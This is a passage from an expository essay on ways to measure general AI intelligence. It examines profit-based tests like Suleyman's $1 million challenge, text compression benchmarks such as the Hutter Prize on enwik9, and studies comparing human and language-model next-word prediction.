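More elaborate gambling does not improve these odds, because any combination of fair bets leaves the average balance at $100,000. If a share p of agents finish with $1 million and none finishes below zero, the average is at least p × $1 million, so p cannot exceed 10%. Evaluators can use this 10% as a baseline. An agent that reaches the target clearly more often, without borrowing, must have some advantage over a fair gamble.

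Requiring several passes removes most of the lucky agents. A gambler's chance of passing three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Suppose 10 skilled agents, each with an 80% chance of passing a trial, take the test alongside the 1,000 gamblers. After one trial, about 8 skilled agents and 100 gamblers have passed, so only 7% of the passing agents are skilled. After three trials, about 5 skilled agents and one gambler have passed every time, so about 84% are skilled. But requiring three passes also excludes about half of the skilled agents.

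An evaluator could avoid some of those false fails by counting passes instead of requiring an unbroken run. In 20 trials, a gambler would pass twice on average and would pass five or more times only about 4% of the time. Running 20 trials at the same time would require $2 million in starting money, and if each took a year, the model would be a year old by the time it was scored. The trials would also need separate markets, since 20 copies selling similar products would take each other's customers.

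Suleyman's rules require the AI to design and sell a product, which excludes casino gambling. A product launch still involves a lot of luck, since a celebrity may mention one gadget and ignore another that is just as good. Evaluators could help separate skill from luck by reading the agent's plans to see whether it had good reasons for its decisions, but then customers would no longer be the only judges.

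### Capital, legal standing and falling prices

Two equally skilled agents can earn different amounts if they start with different resources. An agent that makes 10% on $1,000 earns $100, and one that makes 10% on $1 million earns $100,000. Comparing percentage returns corrects for this only if both agents have equally good opportunities. A small trader might double its money on a few rare books, but there may not be $1 million worth of such books to buy. A larger trader, though, can rent a warehouse and get discounts for bulk orders.

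How much an AI earns also depends on its legal standing. Websites blocked OpenLife's agents with phone checks, and Andon Labs had to sign the lease before Luna could open a shop. An AI can sign contracts and hire people through a company willing to sponsor it, but may earn nothing without one. A ban on AI-run companies would reduce its score to zero without making it any less capable.

A deeper problem is that prices depend on how scarce a skill is as well as on how useful it is. Suppose a skilled translator charges $200 for a document, and an AI that does the job equally well charges $150. The AI may earn a great deal at first, but once ten companies offer equally good AIs, competition may push the price down to $2. Unless the AI then translates 75 times as many documents, a test based on earnings would show a decline, even though its ability has not changed.

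Freelance work offers some evidence that this has begun. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 freelancers on Upwork from the start of 2021 to early 2026. The results suggest that clients have come to treat workers as more interchangeable since the release of ChatGPT. A less experienced worker with AI can now produce work closer to an expert's, so clients may pay less extra for the expert's record. An earlier study, which its researchers summarise in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022. The effects were especially pronounced among experienced freelancers, even though their skills had presumably not declined.

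Upwork (2026) gives a more favourable account, based on its own marketplace data and a survey of 2,400 skilled US workers. It reports that AI is raising the premium on work that depends on judgment while putting pressure on execution tasks. Upwork profits from freelancing, so it has a reason to emphasise the good news. Its findings are compatible with the academic ones, because AI can lower the value of a skill by making it plentiful and raise the value of scarce skills that complement it. In either case, pay changes with the supply of a skill even if each worker's ability stays the same.

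Some of the most useful achievements earn their creators very little. A mathematician who proves an important theorem usually cannot charge the people who use it. An AI that published a cheap cure for a disease might earn less than one that persuaded people to buy a useless supplement, and a test based on profit would then rank the supplement seller higher.

### Most people would fail

Few adults could turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing and selling a product, even with several years to do it. Most teachers, nurses and engineers would probably fail, although they have general intelligence by any ordinary standard. Failing Suleyman's test therefore does not show that a system is below human level. The target is closer to what an unusually successful, and probably lucky, entrepreneur achieves.

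Comparing an AI with people under the same conditions would be more informative. An evaluator could give 100 adults and 100 copies of the AI the same starting money, tools and time limit. If the typical adult lost $20,000 and the typical copy lost $10,000, the AI would be better than most people at this task, even though nearly all of both groups failed to reach $1 million. The choice of people would also matter, since 100 shopkeepers would set a very different standard from 100 students.

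Andon Labs' estimate of $63,000 describes what a strong strategy could earn, not what a group of people did earn, so it does not provide this comparison. GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is well below that estimate but may be above what a typical adult would make on a first attempt. Andon Market's $38,000 loss is similarly hard to judge, because new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and no human manager has run a matching shop with the same lease and budget.

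A system can also pass without being human-level. If the rules allowed financial trading, a program could make $1 million by exploiting small price differences between stock exchanges, even if it could do nothing else. Suleyman's sequence of tasks makes this harder, since inventing a product and dealing with a factory require different skills. An agent might still learn one reliable formula, such as putting slogans on mugs, and repeat it without being able to run any other business. Evaluators could guard against this by changing the industry for each trial, but each trial would take months.

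### Output of the whole economy

If one agent's earnings depend too much on luck and circumstances, an alternative is to measure the output of the whole economy. AI that could do most human work should eventually raise total output by a large amount, which no single lucky product could do. People also care about economic output for its own sake.

Economic output is an even slower measure than profit. It can take years for companies to buy the AI, reorganise their work around it and retrain their staff, all of which has to happen before output rises. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Governments publish estimates of output every few months and often revise them long afterwards. Output statistics also depend on prices. If an AI prepares a $300 tax return for $1, measured spending on tax returns falls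 by $299, and statisticians have to estimate how much of the service people still received.

Attributing growth to AI is harder still, because interest rates, trade, energy prices and the size of the workforce all change at the same time. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to a country's growth each year, while other causes make growth vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After n years, the standard error of average growth is 1.5/√n. It takes 100 years for this to fall to 0.15 points, half of AI's contribution, even if the variation is independent from year to year and the growth rate without AI is known exactly. By the same standard, economists could detect an extra 3 points a year in national statistics after a single year, but they couldn't tell from those statistics which AI systems had caused it, or whether it came from one general system or many narrow ones.

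## Compression of human text

In a compression test, an evaluator gives a program a body of human writing, the program produces a smaller file from which it can rebuild the original exactly, and the evaluator counts the bytes in that file. The test takes hours or days, while measuring an agent's profit takes months and measuring a country's output takes years. It needs no judges or customers, and anyone can check the result.

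The case for treating that count as a measure of intelligence is that a program can shorten a text only by finding regularities in it, and human writing has many kinds. Some are simple, such as the u that follows nearly every q in English, while others depend on grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of the world. The better a program can use them to guess a word, the less it has to store. The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, written for a contest in compressing Wikipedia, includes a passage about web documents with twelve words missing. A program that only matches patterns can guess that two gaps before "documents" hold "HTML" and "XML", because those words came before "documents" earlier. Filling the gap in "of which there are ___ types" requires counting the types that follow.

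### How a prediction becomes a shorter file

Arithmetic coding uses a predictor's probabilities to compress text. It encodes each symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that symbol. This equals the predictor's log loss on the symbol.

With a weak predictor that always treats 32 symbols (the letters, a space and five punctuation marks) as equally likely, each letter takes 5 bits to encode, so the word "the" takes 15. A stronger predictor that has learned some English might give "t" a probability of 1/8 at the start of a word, "h" 1/2 after "t", and "e" 1/2 after "th". The letters then take 3, 1 and 1 bits, for a total of 5.

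The coder turns these probabilities into digits by dividing the numbers from 0 to 1. Each possible first letter gets a stretch as long as its probability, in an order fixed beforehand. Suppose "t" gets the stretch from 0.75 to 0.875. The coder divides that stretch among the possible second letters, and "h" gets half of it, from 0.75 to 0.8125. Then "e" gets half of that, from 0.75 to 0.78125. Every binary fraction that begins 0.11000 lies in this last stretch, so the coder stores the five digits 11000. The decoder runs the same predictor, finds that the number lies in the stretch for "t", writes "t" and repeats the process. With the weak predictor, the final stretch would be only 1/32,768 long, and the coder would need 15 digits.

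Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole file, not to each letter, so a language model's total log loss on a text is almost exactly the size of the compressed file it could produce. Researchers usually divide this total by the length of the original to get bits per byte. Uncompressed text has 8 bits per byte, and a lower figure means better compression.

Turning a compressor back into a predictor is harder. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that next-word predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve order, meaning that the compressed texts sort in the same alphabetical order as the originals. The equivalence fails for compressors that scramble the order if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist. In principle, then, a program could compress well without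 offering any practical way to predict the next word. This matters little for the leading text compressors, which make a prediction at every step.

### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1999, Matthew Mahoney argued that ideal text compression is a harder problem than passing the Turing test. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are ___". To compare the two tasks, Mahoney used three probability distributions over replies to the judge's questions: L for the human's replies, M for the machine's, and J for the replies the judge expects from a person. Cross-entropy is the average log loss when the replies come from one distribution, P, and the predictions from another, Q:

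H_Q(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

The judge mistakes the machine for the human if its replies are less surprising than the human's, which means H_J(M) < H_J(L).

A machine can achieve this without replying as people do. Suppose people answer a certain question "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, and the judge knows this, so J = L. The human's replies surprise the judge by 0.81 bits on average. A machine that always says "yes" surprises the judge by only 0.42 bits, so it wins. GPT-4.5 may have benefited from a similar effect when judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

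The same trick fails in compression. A compressor that gives "yes" a probability of 99% encodes each "yes" in 0.01 bits but each "no" in 6.64 bits, an average of 1.67 bits. A compressor that uses the true probabilities averages 0.81 bits, the lowest possible average. Unlike winning the Turing test, optimal compression requires M = L.

In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney explains how a perfect compressor could pass the Turing test. If a machine could compute the probability P(s) of every string s that a person might write, it could answer a question q by choosing each reply a with probability P(qa)/P(q). Its replies would have the same distribution as the person's, so no judge could tell them apart.

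This argument applies only to a perfect model of human writing. Nobody has one, and nobody could confirm that they had one, because the true distribution L is unknown. It also doesn't follow that a compressor close to the ideal is close to human intelligence. Suppose a detective novel of 500,000 characters compresses to 500,000 bits. A reader who has worked out which of eight equally likely suspects is guilty saves 3 bits when the detective names the murderer. A compressor could easily save 3,000 bits by learning how the author uses commas.

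Mahoney tested seven imperfect compressors on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*, then damaged the text by swapping phrases, whole words, or letters within words. The damage worsened compression more for the better compressors, so they had been making more use of the structure of English. But swapping phrases breaks up familiar word sequences as well as meaning, so the experiment cannot isolate how much the compressors gained from meaning. The best compressor needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice*, while experiments with human guessers suggest that about 1 bit is possible.

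### One gigabyte of Wikipedia

Mahoney later ran a public ranking of compressors, and Marcus Hutter, co-author of *Universal Intelligence*, funded a prize. The ranking and the prize now use enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. Mahoney chose a gigabyte partly because a person processes about that much language in a lifetime.

*Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which Mahoney maintains, ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that decompresses it. Entrants may use any hardware and take as long as they like. The Hutter Prize requires programs to run on a single processor core without a graphics chip, using less than 10 GB of memory and less than 100 GB of disk space. Its main page gives a time limit of 50 hours, but its FAQ gives 100. An entrant who beats the record by at least 1% receives a share of €500,000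 equal to the percentage improvement.

These are some results on enwik9, with times from different machines:

| Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322,630,796 | 2.58 | under 2 minutes |
| xz | 197,368,568 | 1.58 | 1.6 hours |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | 0.88 | 3.1 days |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 0.87 | 7.2 days |
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 0.86 | 2.8 days |
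| tufazip | 105,388,353 | 0.84 | not listed |

According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the prize record with fx2-cmix in September 2024. The prize lists its size as 110,793,128 bytes, slightly more than the benchmark does, presumably because the prize also counts the compression program. Other developers have since built on fx2-cmix, and at least one of their programs, *cmix-obias*, is a prize submission, so the record may have been broken. On the benchmark, nncp led in March 2026. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, reports taking second place on 7 September, so the leading result on that date was smaller than tufazip's.

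Nobody knows how far enwik9 can be compressed. The limit is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no program can compute this for every string. Mahoney gives a short proof. If such a program existed, another short program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. But the searching program would itself be shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Compression scores can therefore rank programs, but they can't measure how far any program is from the limit.

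### Why the program counts towards the size

If the score did not include the program's size, the winning entry would be a program that contained a copy of enwik9 and printed it, with an empty compressed file. Counting the program's size gives that entry a score of a full gigabyte, three times worse than gzip. It also discourages partial memorizing, since a list of place names that adds 50,000 bytes to the program improves the score only if it shortens the compressed file by more than 50,000 bytes.

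The Hutter Prize FAQ expresses the total for a text X and a model M as

C(M) + log₂ 1/P(X|M),

where C(M) is the length of the model and the second term is its log loss on the text. If the model knows the text by heart, the second term is zero but the first is as large as the shortest description of the text. If the model treats every text as equally likely, the first term is tiny but the second is no smaller than the original file. A good score requires a short model that predicts well.

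Modern language models predict extremely well but are very large. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) combined arithmetic coding with existing language models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, better than PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound. This is good evidence that its ability to find patterns was general. But Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so if the model's size is counted, its score on a gigabyte of text would be over 400 times worse than gzip's.

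Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran a similar test on text that appeared a year after the models did, so they are unlikely to have memorized it. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, compressed a megabyte of 2026 news to 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip. A version with 14 billion parameters reached 0.60. Counting the weights, at one byte per parameter, raised the smaller model's score to 4,801 bits per byte, about 600 times the size of the uncompressed text. The model would have to compress about 2.9 GB of similar news before it beat zstd, an ordinary compressor.

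A developer can use a large network without storing its weights. The compressor and the decompressor both start with the same random weights. The compressor encodes a stretch of text using its current predictions, the decompressor recovers it, and both then train on that stretch in the same way, so their weights stay identical. Only the code counts towards the size. However, the network starts out untrained, so it uses many bits on the early text. Tufazip reduces this number by including a small pre-trained network that takes up 4.33 MB. It expands this network to 163 million parameters and keeps training it while processing the file. At one byte each, those parameters would take up more space than tufazip's entire entry.

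### A terabyte for a hundredth of a bit

The essayist Gwern objects in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that counting a program's size toward its score also shuts out modern AI, and writes that a model like GPT-5 comes out "stupider than a cat" by this standard. Suppose one program is a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The larger program makes up for its extra size only after compressing 8 × 10¹² / 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 800 terabytes, which is 800,000 times as much text as enwik9 contains.

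Even a program that predicted enwik9 perfectly, and so needed no compressed file, would have a score equal to its own size. To beat tufazip, it would have to be smaller than 105 MB, which is less space than the weights of even a small language model take up. Every existing large language model therefore fails a test that includes program size in the score, while fx2-cmix, which cannot answer a question, gets one of the best results.

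Gwern adds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years. Between July 2019 and September 2024, the prize's record fell by only 5%, while OpenAI's models advanced from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. The benchmark has moved closer to modern AI because it doesn't limit hardware. Both nncp and tufazip use Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

In the FAQ, Hutter defends counting the decompressor's size as protection against leaks. A network trained on the whole internet has probably been trained on any public test text, and even a secret test set might have leaked. Large networks may therefore look better than the prize's record-holders partly because they have memorized the test text. Hutter proposes training large networks on the file as they compress it, though he concedes that the biggest ones are too slow to do this within the prize's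 limits. He keeps those limits so that people without expensive hardware can enter, and so that the prize rewards new ideas instead of the largest computing budget.

These are good answers if the purpose is to measure learning, but weaker ones if it is to measure what an existing system can do. A program that starts with almost nothing and reads a lifetime's worth of language can do well only by learning quickly from limited experience, as people do. Someone could train a network with GPT-6 Astra's design from scratch on enwik9, but the result would be very little evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do.

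Gwern's alternative protects against leaks without penalizing large systems. Developers would train on any data they liked and submit a finished system. The organisers would then score it on edits made to Wikipedia over the following month or year, which nobody could memorize in advance. Every entry would have the same compute limit.

Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions. If the champion gave a word in a new edit a probability of 1/4 and an entrant gave it 1/2, the entrant would gain 1 bit. An entrant who copied the champion would gain nothing. A small team could therefore contribute by correcting some of the champion's mistakes, without paying to rebuild the champion's whole system.

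This would probably be a more useful contest for researchers, but the score would be harder to interpret as a level of intelligence, because the number of bits a system gained would depend on how strong the previous champion was. An entrant could also win through a narrow improvement, such as better predictions of how editors update sports tables. Scoring would take a month or a year, whereas enwik9 can provide a score in days.

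### Solving puzzles by compressing them

If compression is closely related to intelligence, a program that only compresses should be able to solve some problems. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested this on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the ARC series. Each puzzle contains several pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, such as "move every object one pixel to the right". The solver then gets one more grid and has to produce its partner.

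Liao and Gu's program, CompressARC, searches for a short description of the entire puzzle, including the missing grid, which it can fill in with any content. A missing grid that follows the same rule as the others takes fewer bits to describe, because the description can reuse that rule. The shortest description is therefore likely to contain the right answer.

CompressARC uses a network with only 76,000 parameters, which generates grids from random numbers. Training reduces the number of bits needed both to specify those numbers and to correct the network's output to match the known grids. The network starts from scratch on each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each, whereas a more conventional network trained only on each puzzle's examples solved 0.75%.

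Liao and Gu built some knowledge into the network. It treats a puzzle as equivalent to the same puzzle rotated, mirrored or recoloured, and they used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve its design. Other methods do better. A brute-force search through possible rules solved 40% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a system based on a language model reached 87.5%. Liao and Gu's result is still direct evidence that searching for a shorter description can solve unfamiliar problems. It supports the idea behind compression tests more than it supports enwik9 in particular, because it does not show that the best compressors of Wikipedia would also be the best at puzzles.

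### Scoring a whole agent in bits

Compression scores normally apply to a model by itself, whereas people increasingly use models with tools. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend the score to the whole system. A sender and a receiver share the same task description, and the receiver has a model and tools. The score is the length of the message that the receiver needs in order to reconstruct a target, such as a chess move or the answer to a question. Qin and Zhang measured how much various additions shortened the message:

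| Target | Addition | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written backwards | a tool that reverses text | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Chess games | a list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Answers to questions | relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |
| Hidden parts of proteins | a similar known protein | 200.65 per sequence | 116.80 per sequence |

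Measuring performance in bits can help developers see progress on tasks that are still too hard for a system to complete. If an improvement raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, the system still fails almost every time, so its success rate looks the same as before, but the compressed message is 90 bits shorter.

The researchers also allowed some inexact reconstructions. For short stories, a language model judged whether the receiver's version kept the characters, events and ending. When the sender made 64 attempts to find a good summary, the average message was 127.5 bits, compared with 445.5 bits for exact reproduction. Inexact reconstruction is closer to how people remember stories, but the score then depends on a judge and on how many attempts the sender makes.

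Qin and Zhang do not count the size of the model or the tools in the compressed length, so a system can again score well by memorizing. A receiver with a database of all the test answers would need almost no message. This does little harm when researchers compare a system with and without one component, as Qin and Zhang did, but it would be a serious problem in a ranking of rival systems. Their agents also reconstruct targets that the sender already knows, which is a different skill from deciding what to do when nobody knows the answer.

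### Patterns and the programs behind them

A compressor that relies on digit frequencies or repeated strings treats the digits of π as random. It needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, for each digit, so a million digits take up about 415,000 bytes. A program that calculates π needs only a few hundred bytes and can produce any number of digits. Someone who finds that program can predict the next digit with certainty, whereas guesses based only on the statistics will be wrong nine times out of ten.

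*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) argues that predictive power depends on finding the program that generated the data, and that statistical compression is no substitute. In one experiment, AI forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences generated by simple rules. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, but TimeGPT-1 and Chronos were right only about half the time, no better than chance. In another, language models had to write formulas or programs that produced given sequences of numbers. As the sequences became more complex, the models' answers got longer, and some simply printed the sequence.

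The experiments are weaker than the argument. The researchers used their own method for estimating complexity to decide which sequences counted as simple, then treated the same method as the gold standard for predicting them. The language models they name, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Compression of enwik9, a file of Wikipedia text, is a flawed measure of general intelligence because a compressor can do very well on it through statistics alone, while being poor at the kind of discovery scientists make when they replace a table of observations with a law. In theory, an ideal compressor would also find any program that generated part of the text and shortened the file, but an encyclopedia contains few long stretches of text that a short program could calculate.

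### Markup, spelling and action

About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and the XML tags that mark the parts of a page, rather than ordinary prose. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the entries are learning grammar and meaning "or just formatting", and suspects that recent ones are overfitted to enwik9. The rules permit overfitting, since an entry does not have to work on any other file.

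Older compressors give an idea of how much the score depends on simple patterns. Tufazip makes enwik9 about 895 MB smaller. Gzip, which has no dictionary or grammar and works mainly by replacing repeated strings, saves 677 MB, or 76% as much. Xz, which also relies on repeated strings, saves 90% as much. Any gains from understanding the text must be mostly in the remaining 10%, along with gains from better handling of spelling, punctuation and markup. Tufazip and nncp differ by only 1.9 MB, and it is impossible to tell from the file sizes alone whether that difference comes from understanding or from better handling of those details.

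Hutter replies that a program that learns rules from the text will beat one with hand-written rules, and will compress other texts well too. He also argues that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to the file means tuning it to human knowledge. An evaluator could test the first claim with little effort by adapting the leading programs to accept any file and running them on a different gigabyte of prose without markup. If the ranking changed, the original scores would have depended partly on enwik9's peculiarities.

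People cannot take a compression test, even if they understand every word of the text. A decompressor has to reproduce the compressor's probabilities exactly, and Mahoney points out that a person's sense of what is likely is imprecise and changes as they learn and forget. To compare people with machines, researchers have to ask people to guess or bet on the next letter instead.

The remaining objection is that compressors do not act. Hutter answers that acting well requires good predictions, and that an agent that has them can use decision theory to choose the action with the best predicted result. But an agent must predict the results of its own possible actions, including ones that nobody has written about. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, had to judge how customers would respond to goods and prices that it had never tried. Ordering the wrong stock also left Luna with less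 money for the next order, whereas a compressor that predicts a word of enwik9 badly makes its file slightly larger but does not change the next word.

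## Next-word prediction compared with people and with other abilities

If program size does not count, a system's score is its average log loss on a text, and even the largest language models can compete. People can compete too, by guessing or betting on the next letter. Few other measures put people and machines on the same numerical scale. To use log loss as a measure of general intelligence, an evaluator has to know what score people get and whether systems with better scores are also better at other things.

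### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), wanted to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average log loss of the best possible predictor. Nobody could tabulate the frequencies of every long string of letters, so he relied on what any English speaker already knows about the language. His subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next character, out of 26 letters and the space, until the guess was right, then moved on to the following character. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

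Shannon took samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson for the main experiment. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess at the next letter was right 80 times out of 100. For someone who knows none of the preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time.

The list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage. An identical twin who always guessed in the same order as the subject could rebuild the text from a list such as "1, 1, 5, 1". The list is therefore one way to store the text, and it takes little space because most of the numbers are ones. Shannon calculated that when the subject knows the previous 100 letters, the list takes at most 1.3 bits per letter.

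The true figure could be lower, because guess counts do not show how confident the subject was. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. If the subject is 80% sure every time, each letter carries 0.72 bits. But the same counts arise if the subject is certain of 60% of letters and has an even choice between two for the other 40%, and then the average is 0.4 bits. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits assumes the pattern of confidence that gives the lowest figure for the observed counts. His overall estimate for ordinary literary English was about one bit per letter.

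### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, measured confidence directly by having people bet. The subject divides some money among the 27 characters, and the amount on the right one is multiplied by 27. If S is the subject's money after n bets, starting from 1, the estimate in bits per character is

H = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ S) × log₂ 27.

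Spreading the money evenly leaves the total unchanged, so S stays at 1 and H is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. Someone who always has half the money on the right character multiplies the total by 13.5 each time, so H is 1 bit, the same as the log loss for a probability of 1/2.

*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reviews these early studies. Shannon's only subject was apparently his wife. Cover and King had 12 people bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography, and their scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Two people who bet on a longer passage from a psychology book scored 1.26 and 1.30.

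Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, and they got 1.22 by extending the trend to unlimited context. They also tried the betting version, but most people gave up before finishing.

A reasonable estimate of human performance is therefore about 1.3 bits per character for careful people at their best, and many people do worse. Shannon's figure of one bit is an estimate for an ideal predictor, and no person in these experiments is known to have reached it. Mahoney thinks the betting results overestimate entropy because people overestimate the chance of rare events. He simulated Shannon's game with computer models whose entropy he knew and also concluded that the true entropy is about one bit.

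### The human mark and the Wikipedia file

Machines were still worse than people at predicting English text in the 1990s. In *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, Teahan and Cleary (1996) trained a statistical compressor on the other volumes of the Jefferson biography and on related writings. The compressor reached 1.46 bits per character, compared with 1.25 for the combined bets of Cover and King's 12 subjects. They doubted that models of this kind could improve dramatically, since people can use meaning and context as well as letter statistics.

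The best compressors now score well below the human mark. In Mahoney's ranking, nncp reduces enwik9 to about 10.7% of its original size, or 0.86 bits per byte, and tufazip does slightly better. A byte is one character in plain English text, so both programs are also below Shannon's estimate of one bit per character.

The comparison is loose because enwik9 differs from the text Shannon used. It contains markup, tables and a long run of articles on American towns, which Mahoney says in *About the Test Data* appear to have been generated automatically from census figures. Such text is easy to compress. But enwik9 also has capital letters and punctuation, which Shannon left out and which add about 0.25 bits per character.

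These differences roughly cancel out. Mahoney removed the markup and tables, spelled out the digits and reduced everything to Shannon's 27 characters, which left 715 MB of text. Most of the best compressors at the time shrank this file by about the same ratio as the original, usually within 3%. He ran those tests long before nncp existed, but they suggest that markup alone does not explain nncp's score.

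The amount of text makes a bigger difference. nncp compresses the whole of enwik9 to 0.86 bits per byte but the first tenth to only 1.19, because it learns as it goes and has less text to learn from. Shannon's subject saw only 100 letters of each passage but had years of reading to draw on. No file length would put nncp and the subject on equal terms, so a fair comparison would have people and trained models predict the same passages.

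### People against small language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models on passages from web pages. In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and saw the right answer after each one. They were right 29% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, beat every person. Practice did not help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and were still right only 26 to 32% of the time.

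The 29% is lower than the 80% that Shannon's subject achieved partly because a token is usually several letters long. Someone with an independent 80% chance of guessing each letter would get a four-letter token right 41% of the time. Tokens can also split words in unfamiliar places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

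A single guess does not measure log loss, and nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so in the second experiment 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2-small. They chose one of 11 percentages, from 1% to 99%, to show how likely each candidate was. From 1,640 answers on 120 passages, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's log loss over the whole vocabulary. It was worse than that of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

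The second result is less certain than the first. Some players found the scoring rules hard to understand, and people who are bad at stating probabilities will score poorly even if they know the language well. The method could also make people look better than they are, because it tends to underestimate the loss of any predictor that differs from GPT-2-small. People clearly lost in the first experiment, which does not depend on stated probabilities.

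Models therefore passed the human score for next-word prediction on ordinary web text by 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Using that score as a threshold for general intelligence would wrongly include GPT-2-small, which nobody would call human-level AI, and wrongly exclude most people.

Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though they were worse at predicting the next word. A writer needs only one good way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh up all the plausible ways, including differences in punctuation and phrasing that no reader would care about. Knowing a huge number of names and facts also helps in predicting web pages. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have outpredicted people partly by storing more general knowledge than people can, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

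### Benchmark scores and bits per character

A scale can be useful for ranking models even if a human's score on it means little. The best evidence that text prediction ranks models well comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested 31 language models from different companies on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured each model's loss on about 100 million characters of recent text for each subject: web pages for knowledge, computer code for coding, and research papers for mathematics.

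Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The overall correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect falling line. The models differed in design, training text and size, so the pattern is not just one company's larger models beating its smaller ones.

The measurement also needs little text or computing time. The correlation stopped improving once the test text reached about 3 million characters, or roughly 650,000 tokens. One graphics chip can run a small model over that much text in minutes.

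Later researchers have built on the correlation. *Information Capacity* (2025), for example, measures how well models compress text relative to the computing they use, because larger models predict better but need more computing. It proposes using this measure to compare model families and to predict the performance of other models in the same family.

Even in Huang and colleagues' data, models with the same loss differed in ability. Benchmark scores typically deviated from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points. If those deviations are independent, two models with the same loss would typically differ by about 4.4 points, enough to change their order on many leaderboards. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored consistently higher on coding benchmarks than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on private material similar to the tests, but could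 not check.

The choice of text also matters. Loss on general web pages was a much weaker guide to mathematics scores than loss on mathematics papers, and loss on computer code was a much weaker guide to general knowledge. A single number for text prediction therefore depends on which texts someone chooses to include, much as an automation rate depends on which jobs are sampled.

The correlation also holds only among systems built in broadly the same way. All 31 models were language models trained on enormous amounts of text. People would lie far from the line, since they predict text worse than GPT-2-small but in 2024 could do school mathematics better than many of the models. Huang and colleagues call the linear relationship "a universal principle", but it fails for people, the only undisputed examples of general intelligence, so it is better described as a regularity among language models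 of that period.

### One token in a thousand

Average loss can hide a large difference in reasoning between models because very few tokens depend on reasoning. Suppose models predict an engineer's 1,000-token report on a bridge. Six hundred tokens are easy, such as the "of" in "as a result of", and each model's loss on them is 0.1 bits per token. Another 399 are open choices, such as "large" or "considerable", and the loss on them is about 6 bits per token. The last token is the bridge's load limit in tonnes, which a reader can calculate from measurements earlier in the report.

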